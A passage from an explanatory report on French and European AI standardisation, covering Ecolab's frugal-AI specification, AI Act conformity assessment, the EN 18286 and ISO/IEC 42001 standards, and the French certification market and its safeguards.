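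Missing data is an even larger obstacle. The working group calls data from AI suppliers a necessary condition for applying the Spec, and says it is lacking on the impact of proprietary models, cloud infrastructure and processor manufacturing. A company that trains a small model on its own servers can do most of the calculation, but one that pays for access to a commercial chatbot will mostly have to estimate.

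For a company that is just starting, Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI*, an English summary, reduces the work to six steps:

1. Question the need and describe how people will use the service.
2. List all the possible solutions, including those without AI.
3. Assess the environmental impact of each one over its whole life.
4. Make that assessment part of the decision.
5. Monitor how people actually use the service.
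6. Change the roles of the people involved so that someone is responsible for frugality.

The fifth step is easy to neglect. Under the full text, the company reassesses the service if use grows well beyond the forecast and, if necessary, shuts it down.

### What a company may claim in public

The rules depend on how much the company wants to claim:

- **A figure for environmental impact.** The company states what the assessment covers, how it allocated shared equipment, which methods and databases it used, where the computers are, and whether an outsider reviewed the work. The working group recommends a new assessment at least once a year.
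- **A frugal service.** The company also publishes results for all the top-priority indicators, the good practices it followed and their likely effect, and a list of possible negative indirect effects.
- **A positive balance**, meaning that the service prevents more harm than it causes. The company also quantifies the effects of using the service and sets gains against losses for the same indicator, such as emissions. It can't count offsets, purchases of renewable energy or the reuse of waste heat. It also has to disclose any shift from one kind of harm to another, such as using more water to save electricity.

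The rules for claiming a positive balance are strict and would rule out much green advertising. The rules for calling a service frugal have a gap, because the company doesn't have to publish its demonstration that it needed AI, even though that demonstration is the first condition in the definition. A customer who doubts the claim should ask for that document first. The company can also call the service frugal without an outside review of its figures, but it must say whether there was one.

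### Who uses the Spec in France

The French trade press covered the Spec within weeks of its publication. There is much less evidence that companies have used it. On its *Digital ecological footprint* page, Ecolab invites users to email their experiences but reports none. The best-documented uses are two later guides that Ecolab helped write.

The first is Ecolab's *Kit d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle frugale au sein d'une organisation* (June 2025), produced with Hub France IA and AFNOR. The kit reduces the 31 practices to 15 commitments, which were opened to consultation, and lists the kind of employee responsible for each. An organisation can copy the commitments into its AI charter. Some are quite specific, such as showing users the energy or carbon cost of each request to a general-purpose AI system. In the English version, Ecolab's *Engagement kit for frugal artificial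 intelligence within your organisation* (2025), resource constraints still come before performance. But the commitment on training also includes telling staff about the opportunities of AI so that they find new uses for it, which could easily increase total use.

The second guide probably matters more, because it is for public buyers. MiNumEco, a government mission on greener digital technology, wrote it with Ecolab and the state purchasing directorate, and it came out in November 2025. *Fiche pratique pour l'Achat Responsable de solutions d'Intelligence Artificielle (IA)* (2025) says that before buying, project teams should ask whether they need AI at all and look at solutions without it. It then suggests asking suppliers whether they have justified the use of AI, and whether they followed AFNOR's guide or the state's own guide to the ecodesign of digital services. Buyers don't have to ask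 these questions, but a supplier that hopes to sell to ministries has a reason to prepare answers. If enough buyers ask, suppliers may also start to release the data that the Spec needs.

### What survives in European and international work

The closest European successor is prEN 18287, a draft standard on assessing the environmental impact of AI systems and services. JTC 21 approved a preliminary project on the subject on 10 June 2024, while the French group was finishing the Spec. Ecolab presents the project as the European extension of the French work but doesn't name the country that proposed it. France is the most likely candidate, given the timing and the similar contents. But France does not seem to control the project, because CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation* lists an Italian expert, Marzia Bolpagni, as chair.

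The Serbian standards body, ISS (2025), reports that the full project was approved on 30 September 2025. The German version of the draft is dated November 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft's scope closely resembles that of the French document, covering assessment over the whole life cycle, reporting rules, advice on reducing the impact and techniques for judging indirect effects. Its title has changed from "guidelines and metrics" to the firmer "requirements and guidance".

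The scope does not mention frugality or whether a service needs AI. It includes requirements for assessment and reporting, but only guidance on reducing the impact. If the draft lists the comparison with non-AI solutions as a way to reduce impact, the comparison is probably optional.

Two technical reports are less closely related to the French idea. JTC 21's TR 18145, which CEN approved in February 2025, is meant to quantify AI's impact and encourage people to use AI more efficiently, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also covers using AI to save energy elsewhere. Its published summaries don't mention any particular French role. SC 42's ISO/IEC TR 20226 gives an overview of environmental aspects and possible metrics, according to the Indian standards body BIS (2025). The Spec's working group took its description of an AI system's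 life cycle partly from a draft of that report.

The group borrowed its approach to indirect effects from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU has since produced guidance specifically for AI, *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which also covers indirect effects. A multinational may well prefer this guidance to a French document.

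France's leading role is clearest outside the formal committees. In October 2024 the environment ministry brought together experts from ISO, the ITU and the engineering association IEEE to keep these organisations from writing conflicting standards. The experts published a first roadmap at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and updated it a year later as the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026). About two in five of the 45 named contributors work in France, including Fropier and Mathilde Jay, who worked on the Stable Diffusion study and later joined Ecolab. The roadmap keeps the frugality idea almost unchanged, calling the comparison of AI with less costly alternatives "a best practice in itself". It fits France's 2025–2030 strategy of leading on sustainability in AI standards, but it is a plan for cooperation, not a standard that companies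 can comply with.

The AI Act gives the efficiency half of the French idea some legal support. Article 40 requires the Commission to request documents on reporting and documentation that would improve the "resource performance" of AI systems, for example by reducing the energy that high-risk systems use over their lives. It also covers the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The 2023 standardisation request included none of this in its ten subjects. prEN 18287 would suit the part on reporting and documentation, but Article 40 is about using fewer resources for AI, not about whether to use AI. France can still ask for a requirement to consider alternatives to AI in its comments on the draft, but it would have to persuade other countries to accept a test that the law does not require.

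## How a company shows compliance, and what French certification adds

A French company must show that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act before putting it on the market. For example, a company whose software sorts job applicants needs a quality management system, evidence that the software meets the Act's technical requirements, and a completed conformity assessment by 2 December 2027, when the rules for recruitment start to apply. A European standard now covers the quality management system, but the company still has to show largely on its own that the software meets the technical requirements. French bodies also sell AI certificates, which can reassure customers but don't replace any of these steps.

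### Who checks the system

The recruitment company checks its own software. If the software passes, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Hub France IA's *L'évaluation de conformité selon l'AI Act* (2025) sets out who does the checking for each kind of system:

- **Most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists**, such as recruitment, essential public services and critical infrastructure: the supplier.
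- **Biometric systems:** the supplier, if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications (rules that the Commission writes itself). Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, has to do it.
- **AI in products that EU safety law already covers:** whoever that law requires, which is often a notified body.

The delay in the standards therefore costs makers of biometric systems the most, because they have to pay for an outside assessment until they have standards to apply. A customer that substantially modifies a system takes on the supplier's duties, including the assessment.

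In its earlier report on the workshops with AFNOR, Hub France IA expected notified bodies to examine every high-risk system and award a "trusted AI" mark. The final Act requires neither, so a company that still relies on that report may buy a certificate it doesn't need.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

Both of these standards describe how an organisation should manage its work on AI, and companies can easily confuse them.

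| | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | Organisations that supply AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Purpose | Responsible management of AI across the organisation | Compliance with the AI Act, especially Article 17 on quality management |
| Main requirements | Policies and processes for AI risks, data and the life cycle, with continual improvement | Processes for meeting the Act from design to monitoring after sale |
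| Usual proof | A certificate from an outside auditor | The supplier's own check, or a notified body's where the Act requires one |
| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity for what it covers, since October 2026 |

The draft of EN 18286 that DIN, AFNOR and the other national bodies received in October 2025 defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The company starts by identifying those requirements and writing a strategy for meeting them. It assigns responsibilities to named people, then sets up processes for design, testing, data and documentation. After the sale, it has to monitor the system, control changes, manage its own suppliers and report serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system could affect. The draft also has a short clause on environmental sustainability.

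A company that already has a quality system doesn't need a second one. A medical device maker, for example, can add the new requirements to its existing system under ISO 13485, the quality standard for that industry. The draft also lets a small supplier use simpler arrangements than a large one, as long as they provide the protection the law requires.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the final EN 18286 standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard doesn't create a presumption that a company's software is accurate, and a company with an excellent quality system can still sell inaccurate software. In its latest standardisation request, the Commission describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which cover the AI system itself, and does not mention Article 17. A supplier that expects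 to rely on EN 18286 in a dispute should therefore read the terms of Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which cites the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no such effect, because the Commission has not cited it. The Commission found a mismatch between the standard and the Act, which have different aims. The French certifier LSTI explains in *What is the ISO 42001 standard?* that the standard helps organisations manage the "risks and opportunities" of AI. The Act is a product law concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Each system has to comply when it goes on sale, so an organisation could manage its own risks very well and still sell a system that does not comply.

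The work behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can see what it can reuse. It probably already has internal audits, document control and assigned responsibilities, and will mostly need to add the Act's own duties, such as reporting incidents to the authorities.

### What to do without a cited standard

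EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. In late 2026, the requirements for the AI system itself still had no cited standard. The table combines the Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of draft and published standards with the articles of the Act. Nothing in the last column gives a presumption of conformity.

| Requirement | European drafts | What a supplier can use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
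| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Data, including bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality; ISO/IEC TS 12791 on unwanted bias |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970, itself a draft |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | ISO/IEC 12792 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | ISO/IEC 42105, itself a draft |
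| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Other parts of prEN 18229; prEN 18281 for computer vision | ISO/IEC 24029 series, for neural networks |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27001, for general information security |

A supplier needs the technical documentation covered by Article 11 because its whole case for compliance depends on it, even though Article 11 is not one of the ten subjects in the Commission's 2023 request.

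For each article, the recruitment company should write down what the requirement means for its software, how it tested the software, what it found and why the result is good enough. Under Article 10, for instance, it could compare how often the software rejects equally qualified men and women, and explain where the test data came from. The European drafts are a reasonable guide to what the authorities will expect, but they can still change, so the company shouldn't build its product around the details of one clause.

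The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, refers to the delayed preparation of standards. A company that waits for the last standard before it starts testing will waste most of the extra time.

### France's part in the international standards

Many of the stopgaps in the table come from SC 42, which had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. The best-documented French contributions, the 2019 concept of human oversight and Lauriane Aufrant's work on language systems, are quite narrow. Human oversight now has its own draft, ISO/IEC 42105, but experts from many countries have worked on the subject since 2019, so France can't claim sole credit for the text.

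Two other projects fit French interests well. SC 42 has published the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which matches the first axis of AFNOR's roadmap. ISO/IEC 25029, on AI that nudges people towards certain choices, was still a draft in July 2026. The Luxembourg list includes both but doesn't name the experts or countries that led them, so it isn't evidence that France led either project.

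AFNOR planned around ISO/IEC 42001 in 2022 and now sells certification to it, but neither fact shows that French experts shaped the standard's requirements.

France also paid for technical research through the Confiance.ai consortium. The consortium's methods could help most with accuracy and robustness, where a supplier needs something to measure. They have no legal effect unless they become part of a cited standard, but a supplier can use them as evidence if it explains why they suit its system.

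### What French certifiers examine

The national metrology laboratory, LNE, offers the most distinctive French certificate. In 2020 it brought together developers, evaluators and users of AI to write a voluntary certification scheme, and then invited public comments. According to LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, its auditors examine four processes:

1. **Design:** turning the customer's needs into a specification.
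2. **Development:** turning the specification into a working AI function, including training and data quality.
3. **Evaluation:** checking before deployment that the function meets the specification.
4. **Maintenance:** checking that it continues to do so in use.

LNE studies the company's documents and audits the company, and a committee reviews the file before LNE decides. Follow-up audits take place after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew the certificate after three years. Certified organisations include the road builder Colas, the consultancy Axionable and the bank Crédit Agricole, whose managers describe the certificate as an essential step in preparing for the AI Act. These testimonials are weak evidence about the typical client because LNE chose them for its own website.

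The scheme covers machine learning in any sector, so it sets no requirements for what a particular AI function must achieve. If the recruitment company sets a poor accuracy target, it could follow all four processes correctly and still deliver poor software. LNE's process certificate shows that a company has a sound way of working towards performance, robustness, ethics and explainability. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* goes too far in claiming that the certificate reliably demonstrates levels of these qualities.

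LNE can also test systems directly, which gives better evidence about a product. By March 2024 it had carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI systems, mostly in language processing, image processing and robotics, according to LNE's *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*. One of its laboratories surrounds a robot or other system with 360-degree video so testers can see how it reacts to a changing scene. Even a good test covers only the conditions the testers chose. For the recruitment software, they would need realistic applications from the kinds of people who will apply.

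LNE and LSTI certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, as does AFNOR, according to AFNOR's *Maîtrisez et sécurisez vos systèmes d'information*. LNE first reviews the company's documents, then audits it on site. The certification then follows the same three-year cycle as LNE's process certificate. A 42001 auditor may look at how the company tests its software, but the certificate applies to the management system. A buyer who wants to know how the software performs would also need to see the test results.

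### The objection to a certification market

Franck Gambelli objected to this market in 2022, when he was in charge of health, safety and environment at UIMM, the French metal industry federation. In *Normalisation en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, he advised standards bodies not to give in too much to the temptation to make money from AI by artificially stimulating demand for certification and training.

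His reasoning starts with the factory that buys the machine. After an accident, the factory, as the employer, is the first to face civil and criminal liability, so it needs a machine that behaves predictably, with or without AI. He wanted engineers who know industrial machinery to lead the work on industrial uses, and he complained that standards writers hardly noticed the final user. On this view, a certificate for the supplier's management system is of limited help, because the employer needs evidence about the machine.

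Gambelli overstated his case when he wrote that the draft AI Act had no principle of risk analysis, since the 2021 proposal required suppliers to run a risk management system. His federation also represents companies that might have to pay for certificates. But his warning about the market has held up fairly well. SGS's *EN 18286* (2026) advertised training and gap assessments for the standard in the month it was published, three months before the Commission cited it. At least some of the demand for these services is real, because the Act requires a quality management system. His warning applies more strongly to ISO/IEC 42001, which certifiers promote as preparation for the Act although the certificate has no legal effect under it.

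The main safeguard is accreditation, in which an accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. In France that body is Cofrac. *12ème forum Accréditation & Certifications* (Cofrac, 2025) reports 52 accreditations for certifying management systems of all kinds. Of the 531 decisions it lists for Cofrac's certification section, 73 were unfavourable, 42 of them with conditions. A certifier can also get accreditation abroad. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (Bureau Veritas, 2026) announces that the Italian body Accredia has accredited Bureau Veritas, a French company, for AI management systems.

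Accreditation does not catch every bad audit. Cofrac reports that some certifiers for Qualiopi, the French quality mark for training providers, could not show from their records that an audit had happened. Data from several certifiers also listed the same auditor on different audits on the same dates. Cofrac responded with visits to certified providers, starting in January 2026, to compare the audit reports with what is there. In home energy ratings, the government ordered closer checks that certifiers were independent of training organisations. Neither case involves AI, and public money or property prices gave people strong reasons to cheat. AI certificates could create similar incentives if large customers start to require them.

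Separating activities offers some further protection. AFNOR's separate accounts help the state see where its subsidy goes, but the group still has an interest in selling certificates. LNE has a similar conflict, since it sits on JTC 21, SC 42 and AFNOR's AI committee, and sells both certificates and help in preparing for them, including mock audits. A client should ask whether the people who advised it will have any part in the audit or the certification decision.

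The newest safeguard is ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). It was published in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates came before it. A buyer who receives one of those should check whether the certifier has since been audited against the new rules. Even under better rules, auditing an organisation won't show whether the recruitment software rejects good applicants. In July 2026, SC 42 was still working on the ISO/IEC 42119 series, which covers testing AI, and on ISO/IEC 42007, which covers schemes for assessing AI systems themselves.
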